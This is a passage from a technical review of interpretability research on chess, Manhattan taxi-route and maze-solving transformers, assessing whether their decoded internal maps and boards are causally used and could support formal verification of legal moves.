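The board attack made the probe err, but it usually caused fewer illegal moves than random moves did. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, a badly wrong board should have led to many illegal moves.

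Joint training with the probe did little to prevent illegal moves. For the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to 100.0%, but the illegal-move attack's success rate rose from 97.2% to 97.6%. So the probe could read the board almost perfectly from a network that the attack could still force into an illegal move in almost every game.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer. One gives the direction of change in the activations that would improve the probe's answer, and the other gives the direction that would improve the next-token prediction. The mean cosine distance between them was between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 networks, so the two directions were nearly at right angles. They infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

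A fourth result is unclear because they define it in two opposite ways. They checked the illegal moves that the board attack provoked against the decoded board. In the results caption, the reported ratio is the share of these moves that would be *legal* on the decoded board, but in the text it is the share that would be *illegal* there. The ratios are low for large datasets, for example 0.193 for the next-token Lichess network. Under the caption's definition, about 81% of that network's illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so a mistaken board can't explain them. Under the text's definition, about 81% would have been legal on the decoded board, which would be strong evidence that the network follows it. Only the caption's definition fits their conclusion, so the wording in the text is probably the mistake.

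Even on that reading, 0.193 is hard to interpret without the same ratio for illegal moves that the network did not choose. The probe misreads about two squares per board in this network, and two wrong squares would seldom make an arbitrary illegal move legal. If the ratio for unchosen moves is much lower than 0.193, the network's illegal moves do tend to match the errors in the decoded board.

### A board read at the wrong layer

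All of this evidence comes from a probe on the last layer. After that layer, the network only converts the vector into token scores, so it can no longer compute legal moves from a board. In Karvonen's 8-layer network, edits worked best at the fifth layer and did almost nothing at the last, and edits to Othello networks also lost their effect in the last layers. Even if the board had determined the moves earlier in the network, it would look irrelevant by the last layer.

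The chess network Leela is a useful comparison because it receives the board as input, so the board must drive its moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, changed a piece on the board and copied the activations for single squares from the altered run into the original one. In the early layers, the square with the altered piece had the largest effect on the chosen move. In the final layers, the destination of the next move mattered most, because the network had already chosen it. Someone who tested only the final layers might conclude that the altered piece had no influence.

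The gradient result is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose the last layer has two coordinates. One holds a fact about the board, and the other holds a move score that an earlier layer computed from that fact. The probe's gradient lies along the first coordinate and the move prediction's gradient lies along the second, so the two are at right angles even though the model used the board fact to compute the move score.

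Near-orthogonality is also the normal case in a space with many dimensions. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The networks had 768 dimensions, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036.$$

The reported distances correspond to average cosines between 0 and 0.034, so the two gradients have little in common at the last layer. But almost any two quantities a large network computes would give a similar result.

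The weakness of the board attack has two other possible explanations. First, the attack looks for positions that confuse the probe, and these need not confuse the network. On the next-token Lichess network, the probe was right on 97.0% of squares but on only 91.8% of those that held a piece or that the probe classified as holding one, so some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the network. Second, a network can use a correct board but apply the rules badly, in which case a better board would not help it much. When Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures by type, the most common ones included moving a piece that cannot move, for instance because it is blocked, and moves such as jumping over pieces or placing the king next to the enemy king. They say that only attempts to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece clearly indicate a wrong board. The errors of Toshniwal and colleagues'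 best-trained network also mostly involved blocked paths and checks.

Joint training may also have been slightly more useful than they suggest. After 60 random moves, the jointly trained Lichess network failed less often against all five opponents. The random opponent's success rate fell from 49.5% to 34.3%, and the illegal-move attack's fell from 86.4% to 79.7%. This could be chance, since there was only one network of each kind, but a better board should help most after 60 random moves.

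These results don't establish that the 24 networks use the decoded board to choose their moves. Karvonen's networks took characters as input instead of squares, had fewer parameters, and were not tested against an opponent trying to provoke errors. His edits show that a chess network can use a board in its middle layers. This is compatible with Balogh and Jelasity's tests, which show that the board left at the end of the network has little further influence.

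### An experiment that would decide

Balogh and Jelasity released their networks, data and code, so someone could make Karvonen's edits in the networks that they attacked. A decisive version would need several changes to both designs:

1. Train probes at every layer, including probes for castling rights and en passant.
2. Choose edits that make some moves legal and others illegal, such as shifting a piece that blocks a rook. Deleting the piece that the network is about to move is too easy a test.
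3. Apply each edit at single layers and at runs of consecutive layers, and keep it in place while the network produces both the starting and the ending square.
4. Compare the results with edits of the same size in random directions, and with edits to squares that have no bearing on the legal moves.
5. Repeat the procedure in the positions where the attacks succeeded, this time correcting any errors in the decoded board.

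*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows why the choice of layer and controls matters. It studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning, using 100 pairs of game boards with different best moves. Copying the answer-position activations at layer 25 of 28 from one board's run into the other's made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. But copying the whole vector this late in the network may transfer a move that the model has already chosen. For chess, the experimenter should therefore change only the directions that encode the board and check for moves that neither original run would have produced.

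If no edit at any layer did better than the controls, Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion would be right for these networks, and the decoded board would be a poor choice of abstract state. If correcting a wrong board in the middle layers turned illegal moves into legal ones, errors in that board would be causing the failures. If the board in those layers was already correct and could be edited in the expected way, but the network still chose an illegal move, the fault would lie in how later layers apply the rules. A verifier could then keep the board as part of the state and concentrate on the later layers.

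## Manhattan taxi routes: a faithful map used unreliably

Chess has far too many positions to test a network on each one, but a street map is small enough to check at almost every intersection. It therefore shows more clearly how a network can hold an accurate record and still make illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a one-way link from one intersection to the next. Each street has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SW, and no two streets leaving the same intersection share a label, so the current intersection and the next turn determine the next intersection.

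A ride is a sequence that starts with the origin and destination, continues with compass directions and finishes with an end token. The network receives no coordinates or list of streets. The end token is legal only at the destination, so the true state is the current intersection and the destination. There are about 21 million such pairs, but the destination never changes during a ride, so a model checker could handle one destination at a time, with only 4,580 states for each.

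### Three sets of rides

| Training set | Rides | Tokens | Parameters of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

For the first set, a program took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and joined each pair by the shortest route. For the second, it did the same after randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways to imitate traffic. For the random walks, which don't use the taxi records, the program picked a starting intersection and a length of up to 100, chose every turn at random from the legal ones, and recorded where the walk ended as the destination.

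A random walk often doubles back, so it tends to end near its start. In a sample of such rides, the median distance from origin to destination was only nine moves. These short distances matter a great deal for the errors of the network trained on such rides.

### Legal turns, failed pairs

On ordinary rides, all three networks produced valid routes 96 to 99% of the time when given an origin and destination that never occurred together in training, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then applied their compression and distinction tests, which compare the continuations a network allows after different prefixes.

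| Training set | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. A linear probe on the last layer of the random-walk network identified the taxi's intersection 99% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network. Yet for half of the sampled states, two routes to the same intersection with the same destination led to different continuations.

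A network can score 0.50 while rarely making errors, because one disallowed turn in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair, as in Othello. Thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 turns, so if disagreements were independent and affected one turn in 3,000, half of the pairs would fail. Consistent with this, the random-walk network scored 1.00 when tested only one move ahead.

The score also depends partly on the threshold chosen for counting a turn as allowed, which was 0.01 in the table. With a threshold of 0.1, compression fell to 0.16. With one in a million, it rose to 0.99, but recall on the distinction test fell to 0.11 because almost every turn then counts as allowed. Some failures remained even at the best compromise that Vafa and colleagues tried, a threshold of one in 10,000, which gave 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall.

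### Redrawing the map from the network's rides

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues had the networks generate 6,400 rides between randomly chosen intersections and looked for a street map on which those rides would be possible. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Place all the true intersections on the map, without any streets.
2. Follow each ride from its origin. If the map already has a street for the next turn, take it.
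3. If it doesn't, but Manhattan has such a street, add the true street.
4. If Manhattan has no such street either, add a false one. It leads to whichever intersection within half a mile lets the ride continue for the most moves.
5. Abandon the ride if the intersection already has four exits and needs another, or if the ride ends away from its destination.

The method favours the network because it adds a false street only when a ride can't continue without one. Even so, the map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and many that would have to pass over other streets. The algorithm had to abandon 1,987 of the 6,400 rides.

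A few errors in otherwise correct rides might have produced the same tangled map. To test this, Vafa and colleagues took valid rides and replaced one turn's label with a random one in 20% of them, matching the share of the network's own rides that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these corrupted rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors aren't just occasional slips in transcribing a correct map.

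The control rules out only that one kind of error. When a program relabels a single turn, the rest of the ride still fits the true route, so the algorithm can usually account for the error by adding a false street to an adjacent intersection. But a network with a perfect map could occasionally represent the taxi as being at an intersection several blocks from its true position. The rest of the ride would then fit the wrong position, and the algorithm would have to draw a long street to get there, so this network would produce flyovers too. To test for this, the control would have to move the taxi to a wrong intersection and continue the ride from there.

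### Detours

The detour test is the same as in Othello, except that each replacement must leave the destination reachable. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Network and kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random turns | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random turns | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random turns | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
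| Random walks, least likely turns | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The detours caused the two networks trained on shortest paths to fail, but the random-walk network still completed 97% of its rides when a program replaced half of its turns at random. It is hard to see how it could do that if its internal map resembled the reconstructed one. MIT's news article about the work, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, therefore overstates the result when it reports that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

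### Reading the taxi's position and moving it

A reanalysis from September 2026 looked inside this network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a direction in the activations for each intersection by simple averaging. If $c_v$ is the average activation when the taxi is at intersection $v$, and $\bar c$ is the average over all intersections, the direction is

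$$u_v = c_v - \bar c.$$

They read the position in a new ride by choosing the intersection whose average activation was closest to the current one. At layer 18 of 48, this was right 99.7% of the time, slightly better than a trained linear probe. Of the 4,497 intersections that occurred in the test rides, 99.6% were read correctly at least 90% of the time, and the worst was read correctly 77.8% of the time. Another 83 intersections never occurred in the test rides, so the method was not tested on them.

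To find out whether the network uses this record, they edited it:

1. Pick a destination $D$ and two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move away from it but need different turns to reach it.
2. Give the network a ride whose only turn so far takes the taxi to $X$.
3. At layer 11, subtract the direction for $X$ and add the one for $T$: $h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$.
4. Check whether the network's most probable next token is now the turn from $T$ to $D$.

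The edit succeeded in 93.0% of 200 such scenes, compared with 8.0% when it used the directions of random intersections and 0% with no edit. The same 200 scenes were used to choose the strength of the edit, but the result also held in a larger set of 24,877 scenes. In that set, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections that allowed the test.

One edit at one layer was enough to relocate the taxi, whereas the Othello network restored the old board unless the edit was repeated at later layers. This may be because the taxi had made only a single turn, which left hardly any earlier positions from which later layers could recover its original location. The result therefore doesn't establish that one edit would relocate a taxi in the middle of a long ride.

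The directions also determine which turns are legal. Beckmann and colleagues passed each intersection's average activation at layer 31 directly to the network's output step and counted turns with a probability above 1% as legal. This gave exactly the right set of turns for 99.4% of intersections.

### Do the positions know their neighbours?

To be a map, a list of intersections and their legal exits must also include where each exit leads. Beckmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the network also represents the streets that connect the intersections.

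The first experiment injects a position and measures the effect after a turn. The prompt has places for an origin, a destination, a position and a turn, in that order. The experimenters replaced the activations at the first three places with averages over many rides, which removes nearly all information about any particular route. They then added the direction for one intersection at the third place, in every layer from 1 to 18, and fed in a legal turn at the fourth. At the fourth place, they measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most as they strengthened the injection. For 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, it was the direction for the intersection to which the street leads, compared with about one in 4,500 by guessing. That intersection was among the top five for 93.3% of the streets.

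The second test uses ordinary rides. For each of the eight compass labels, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the current activation, the direction of the intersection that this turn would reach, including turns the taxi didn't take. They left a quarter of the intersections out of training and tested the probes only on those. The predicted direction was closest to the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. The same procedure identified the current intersection 99.3% of the time, so most of the errors are about the streets, not the taxi's position.

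In the first test, the network itself computes the successor, but from an artificial prompt. The second test uses natural activations, but the probe does part of the computation. The probe might learn a general rule such as "go one block north", since a linear map can also recover latitude and longitude from the intersection directions. Such a rule would be a real regularity in the network's record, but the network might not use it.

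The injection test is also less reliable than its result suggests. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and repeated both tests at several stages. Between 30,000 and 300,000 training steps, the share of streets with the right successor in the top five fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, even though the accuracy of the street probes rose from 72.4% to 82.6% and the network got better at driving. They suspect that the network came to rely more on earlier positions, which the artificial prompt leaves out. A low score on the injection test is therefore not evidence that a network fails to represent streets, though a high score is still evidence that it does.

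A model checker doesn't need either score to be perfect, because it can take the transition function from the real street map. The transition condition then holds wherever the position is read correctly before and after a turn. The tests instead bear on whether anything in the network makes the next position follow from the previous one.

### Looking back at earlier positions

The Othello network computed each board afresh from the list of moves, but the taxi network relies heavily on the positions it has already computed. In rides of 27 to 34 moves, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the activations at all earlier turns and reran only the last step. They could then read the current position correctly 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. The table shows how much of this loss they avoided by leaving the most recent positions in place.

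| Earlier positions kept | Present position read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| The last one | 60.0% |
| The last six | 91.7% |
| The last twenty | 99.2% |
| All | 99.8% |

Removing the directions for the earlier *turns* instead had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 99.0%. So the network works out where the taxi is mainly from where it recently was. Some part of the computation has to combine several turns at once, because advancing one intersection per layer from the origin would cover at most 18 moves by layer 18, and the position is readable there after much longer rides.

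This result is more promising for a proof by induction than the Othello result, where a correct board after $n$ moves gave no reason to expect a correct one after $n+1$. However, the induction hypothesis would have to cover a stretch of recent positions, because the last one alone leaves four readings in ten wrong.

### A compass for the destination

To choose among the legal exits, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in its activations where the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They sorted rides into 16 groups by true bearing and averaged the activations in each group, after removing what is specific to each intersection. One axis of the plane is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the cosine of its group's bearing, and the other is the same sum with sines.

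The angle of an activation on this plane matched the true bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the angle to a chosen bearing at every move, the taxi headed that way over the next 12 moves, also with a median deviation of 18.1°. Removing a random plane had no effect, but when they removed this one, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, even though at least 99.5% of the turns remained legal.

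Legality and direction thus come from largely separate parts of the network. Even so, a verifier that checks only for illegal turns needs the destination in its state as well as the intersection, as the network's errors under stress show.

### How a correct position gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues call the rides behind the reconstructed map a stress test because their destinations are a median of 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. The network reached the destination in 81% of these rides and made an illegal turn in 8.5%. The rest stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. The earlier noise control corrupted 20% of its rides, so it had more than twice as many rides with a wrong turn as the network produced. The tangled map must therefore come from the kind of errors the network makes rather than their number.

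The errors arise from the way the network stores intersections. It represents more than 4,500 of them as directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, and 90% of the variation in those directions fits into 244 dimensions. The directions therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48.1°, so when one is active, the other is partly active too.

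Suppose the taxi is at $T$. Let $w$ be the strength of the activation along the direction for $T$, let $c_n$ be the cosine of the angle between the directions for $T$ and for another intersection $n$, and let $z_n$ be whatever the rest of the activation happens to contribute along $n$. The two intersections then score

$$\text{score}(T) = w, \qquad \text{score}(n) = w\,c_n + z_n,$$

and the wrong one wins if

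$$z_n > w\,(1 - c_n).$$

For a close neighbour, with $c_n$ around 0.67, a strong signal of 500 leaves a margin of 165. If the signal falls to 250, the margin halves, and noise that was harmless before can now put the taxi in the wrong place. When Beckmann and colleagues deliberately weakened the position signal in healthy rides and added noise, the network began to choose illegal turns.

Most such slips have no visible effect. The intersections have 104 distinct sets of legal exits, and 91% of the directions lie closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. A slip therefore usually substitutes an intersection with the same exits, so the next turn is still legal, and the model can then use the earlier positions to correct the error. In the stress test, the position was wrong after 1.52% of moves, and in about two thirds of these cases it was right again within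 five moves.

This grouping resembles the one in the Othello networks that treated boards with the same legal moves alike. It appears early in training. After 3,000 steps the smaller network had the right exits for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be read reliably. The network first learned what kind of corner the taxi was at and then which corner it was. The grouping hides errors from someone testing the network from outside, because a test of legal turns can't detect when the network's record of the taxi's position shifts to another corner with the same exits.

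When the network does make an illegal turn, the cause varies. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 cases from the stress test:

| Kind of failure | Share | Illegal probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The record points to an unrelated intersection | 29% | 63% |
| The record points to an intersection with an overlapping direction | 25% | 80% |
| The record is correct, but other active intersections add illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
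| A signal to stop is active, late in a ride and far from the destination | 16% | 74% |
| The illegal turn was very improbable but was sampled anyway | 6% | – |

The third row is the most awkward for verification. In about a quarter of the failures, a decoder would have reported the right intersection while the network favoured a turn that doesn't exist there, so even a perfect reading of the position isn't enough to determine which turns the network allows.

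The signal tends to be weak when the taxi has gone a long way and still has far to go. States with at least 60 moves behind them and 20 ahead make up 0.1% of states in ordinary random walks. In the stress test, they make up 5.4% of states but account for 57.4% of illegal turns. The signal also weakens on improbable routes and at intersections whose directions have many others close by. When the researchers changed only the destination, from a near one to a far one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases. Leaving the destination out of the state would therefore discard something that affects legality.

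Repeated detours cause the same problem. A single forced turn disturbs the record no more than a turn the network chooses itself. But the least likely legal turn nearly always points away from the destination, so repeated detours leave the taxi far from it after many moves, on a route that random walks would hardly ever take. When such detours were forced three quarters of the time, 25.6% of 10,000 rides contained an illegal turn.

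### Two routes to one corner, and what comes after

The low compression score was the best evidence for an incoherent map, because the network seemed not to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of prefixes from the test. Both prefixes gave the correct, shared intersection in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that went on to fail, so the errors arose later, during the continuations.

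An experiment with fixed prefixes confirmed this. For each of 60 intersections, it used two routes of 12 moves and changed only the destination token.

| Distance to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
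| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Longer continuations can't fully explain the higher failure rate, although they do offer more chances to fail. Between the third row and the last, the continuations grow by about a third, while the rate of illegal turns rises more than eightyfold. The same two routes pass nearly every time when the destination is close but fail five times in six when it is far away.

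A high score on this test doesn't prove that the map is good either, because a network can give two prefixes the same wrong continuations. After only 200 training steps, the smaller network scored 0.404, although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

One part of the original finding still holds. The test gives both prefixes the same continuation, so if the network allows a turn after one and not after the other, the difference must come from the prefixes. The two routes lead to the same decoded position but leave different traces in the activations, which can still affect whether a turn passes the threshold many moves later.

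### Reinforcing the signal

If weak position signals cause the failures, strengthening them should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move and reran all three tests.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
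| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns, so the network can use its map better than it normally does. It removed only about a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the failed detours. The remaining failures may come partly from noise that the edit leaves in place and partly from causes that nobody has identified.

The experiment is useful for diagnosis, but the edit is of little practical use as a remedy because it needs a separate program to track the taxi's true position. A program with that information and the street map could just block illegal turns, without any proof about the network.

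Both teams are right about the network trained on random walks, because their claims concern different things. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the world by a network's outputs, which must allow all the legal continuations, and no others, after every prefix. The network doesn't meet this definition, and the reanalysis doesn't dispute that. But the reanalysis does undermine the inference from disorderly outputs to a disorderly internal map. The network's internal map contains nearly all the intersections and most of the streets, and the network uses the positions when it chooses a turn.

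### Networks trained on shortest paths

For the other two networks the original verdict holds up much better. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits mostly work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
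| Successor found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right exits | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Deviation when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Stress rides with no illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

These networks represent direction well but represent little of the street map. That is enough to produce excellent routes when the streets ahead resemble those in training, and it explains why a few detours ruin the routes.

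The first row seems to contradict the linear probe of Vafa and colleagues, which found the position in the shortest-path network 91% of the time. The difference comes from the decoder. In a separate experiment on that network, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time and the averaging method only 53.9%. Yet edits along the probe's directions worked in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages. A sufficiently well-trained probe can therefore read the position, but editing along the directions that read it best isn't the best way to control the network. A verifier who relied on the probe's 91% would have picked a record that the network mostly doesn't use.

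In Othello, the network trained on expert games had also seen far fewer games, so its weakness could have come from either the kind of games or their number. The taxi comparison is cleaner because the noisy-path network has the same design as the random-walk network and processed more training tokens, 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, although it went over the same rides five times. It still has hardly any map, which suggests that the kind of routes is the cause, since sensible routes leave out most of the turns a taxi could take.

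Independent work on a toy problem supports this. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained networks on 4 × 4 grids, some to continue random walks and others to find shortest paths. Erasing all the earlier direction tokens before the early layers made the random-walk network fail to complete loops of four or more moves, but erasing them at layer 8 or later did no harm, because by then the network had turned the directions into a position. The shortest-path networks depended on the direction tokens in every layer. However, the training routes weren't the only difference, since the shortest-path networks also had to plan a route from a description of the grid.

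How long a network trains matters too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one. Beckmann and colleagues measured the one with ordinary training. Its streets were somewhat harder to read than the large network's, at 81.9%, but it lost track of its position only about a third as often, and 96.7% of its stress rides were legal. It navigated better even though its map was no better, which fits the view that the large network's main weakness is tracking its position.

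Changing the training task may also help. Teaching the network to predict its own next activation reduced the slips further. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from training on several future tokens at once, although Teoh and colleagues found that this improved the response to detours but did not change compression.

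### What long rides require of a proof

The street map avoids the main obstacle in the earlier cases, because a model checker can explore its 4,580 intersections in moments and the transition function is known exactly. The remaining problem is that the link between this small model and the network is weak on long rides.

The 94 failed pairs are counterexamples to the sufficiency condition. The two prefixes in each pair have the same decoded intersection and the same destination, but the network allows different continuations after them. A checker that used only those two facts would wrongly conclude that the network never makes an illegal turn, because the decoded intersection almost always comes with the right exits.

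The errors also accumulate over a route. When the destination was more than 60 moves away, the network made 9.18 illegal turns per 1,000. If these errors were independent, a continuation of 85 moves would have only about a 46% chance of containing none. For the nearest destinations, the same calculation gives 99.9% over 17 moves. A tester who used only short rides could easily conclude that the network was sound.

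It would be hard to restrict the proof to the rides that the network handles well. Excluding every state with 60 moves behind it and 20 ahead would still leave more than 40% of the illegal turns found in the stress test. Checking every permitted ride individually is also infeasible, because with two exits at each corner there are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ routes of 99 moves from a single origin.

A more promising approach is to add the missing quantity to the state. The inequality for a lost position suggests tracking whether the signal for the true intersection exceeds the interference by a safe margin. A proof would then have to show that a safe margin at recent positions guarantees one at the next. This can't hold on every ride for the network as trained, because the margin runs out on some rides, but it might hold on a precisely described subset, or for a network trained to keep the margin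 wide. The margin would also have to be wide enough to rule out cases where the network had the right position but still made an illegal turn.

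## Mazes and blind navigation: maps from a prompt and from movement

The taxi networks learned one street map in training and used it on every ride, whereas a maze solver receives a different map in each prompt and has to build its record from the prompt's tokens. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. Each prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then names the start and the target. The network continues with the cells along the path. Each connection is four tokens: a cell, a connecting sign, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon.

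The formal state is simple. Let $E$ be the set of open connections, $v$ the current cell and $d$ the target. For a step to the cell $w$,

$$\mathrm{Legal}(E,v,d)=\{w : \{v,w\}\in E\}, \qquad T((E,v,d),w)=(E,w,d).$$

Only $v$ changes, and the latest token of the path gives its value. For a single maze, a checker would explore at most 49 cells. Coverage is much harder, because the grid has 84 possible connections and a prompt can list a maze's connections in any order. A 5 × 5 maze without loops has 24 connections, which can be listed in $24! \approx 6 \times 10^{23}$ orders. Prompts that differ only in this order describe the same state, so the compression test applies to any two of them.

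The two networks that Spies and colleagues studied each have six layers and about 19 million parameters. One, Stan, solved 96.6% of mazes, and the other, Terry, solved 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they represent token order. Stan learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens.

A maze solver can reach the target by an illegal path, one that doesn't keep to open connections. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained earlier maze solvers. The best of these reached the target in 99.2% of 6 × 6 mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths were legal. On 7 × 7 mazes, which were denser than those it was trained on, it reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its paths were legal. Linear probes could still reconstruct most of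 a maze from this network's activations at a single token, the one that begins the path.

### How the network collects the connections

In Stan and Terry, attention heads in the first layer gather each connection at its semicolon by attending one or three tokens back, where the two cells are. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. Of Stan's three, one attends more to "even" cells and the other two mostly to "odd" ones, with even and odd arranged like the colours of a chessboard. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together the heads pick up both ends of a connection.

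After about the hundredth token, Stan's heads instead attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A decoder that reads every connection at its own semicolon would therefore make errors in the later part of a long list.

To find out how the network stores the connections, Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. With $x$ for the vector, $f$ for the strengths of the features and $\hat x$ for the reconstruction, the usual form is

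$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d,$$

and training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features. Because the list is longer than the vector (about 2,000 features for 512 numbers here), the method can separate features that the network stores in superposition. No one tells the autoencoder what to look for. On average only 21 features were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions left the networks' behaviour unchanged.

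The researchers still needed labels to match features to connections. For each connection, they trained a decision tree that used the features at the semicolon to predict whether the connection was present. In Terry, one feature was almost always enough. In Stan, the prediction required two, a general feature used at semicolons for every connection and one specific to that connection.

Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit mazes with linear probes failed in networks like Stan. A probe finds a single direction, and moving the activations along it also disturbs the general semicolon feature. This explanation doesn't apply to Terry, where one direction carries the connection. A linear probe at the semicolons might have worked just as well there. The probe's position may matter too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues placed their probes at the token that opens the path,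 where the network may hold a copy of the maze that later layers don't use.

### Opening and closing a passage

Spies and colleagues tested the features by editing them, with 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature to its highest observed value at every semicolon in the prompt. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network's path changed to suit the altered maze. They counted only mazes the network had solved correctly before the edit.

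Adding a connection worked better than removing one. Stan followed an added connection in 35% of cases and never responded correctly to a removal. However, the removal test started from prompts with an extra connection. These were longer than any Stan had trained on, so it could not solve them even before a connection was removed. Stan's failures therefore don't show that removal is harder, and only Terry's results are evidence of a real asymmetry.

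Even there, the comparison is uneven because an addition writes a strong signal at every semicolon, while a removal changes little except at the one semicolon where the feature was active. The signal's strength matters, since additions with a fixed value were mostly less effective than additions with the highest observed value. A fairer test would add the feature at only one semicolon.

The edits showed that Stan can handle more connections than its prompts can convey. Stan fails when the prompt lists an extra connection, but it sometimes uses the same connection when an edit adds it without lengthening the prompt. Its limit therefore comes at least partly from positions in the sequence for which it never learned good vectors, rather than from the number of connections in its record.

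The asymmetry is awkward for a formal model because a connection should be a variable with two values, open ($r_c = 1$) and closed ($r_c = 0$). In the maze itself, opening a passage and then closing it restores the original state. A causal abstraction that includes both edits requires the network to respond correctly to both. If only opening works, the network may use the passage after an edit to 1, but an edit to 0 doesn't guarantee that it won't.

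Legal-move soundness depends on the value 0, since an illegal move is a step through a closed passage. A cautious abstract model could let the network pass through $c$ whatever the value of $r_c$, but the checker would then report a possible violation at every wall.

The difference may arise because the prompt lists connections and never walls, so the network represents a wall only by the absence of a feature. After an edit removes a connection, the tokens for its two cells are still in the prompt, and later layers may recover the connection from them. If so, setting the feature to zero doesn't reproduce the network's internal state for a maze that never had the connection. A failed removal then doesn't rule out a simulation relation, which concerns only real prompts, but other evidence is needed that a zero on a real prompt keeps the network from moving between the two cells.

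### A map that grows during a walk

A maze in a prompt is laid out in full before the path begins. The random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues had a harder task, because it had to learn the layout of each 4 × 4 grid from the walk itself, with new random names for the cells every time. Its accuracy on the next step was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% after about eleven and rose above 96% beyond thirty. Tests with only very short or very long walks would have missed this drop. In short walks, the network relied on turning back, which is always possible. It apparently stopped doing this before its map was good enough to use instead.

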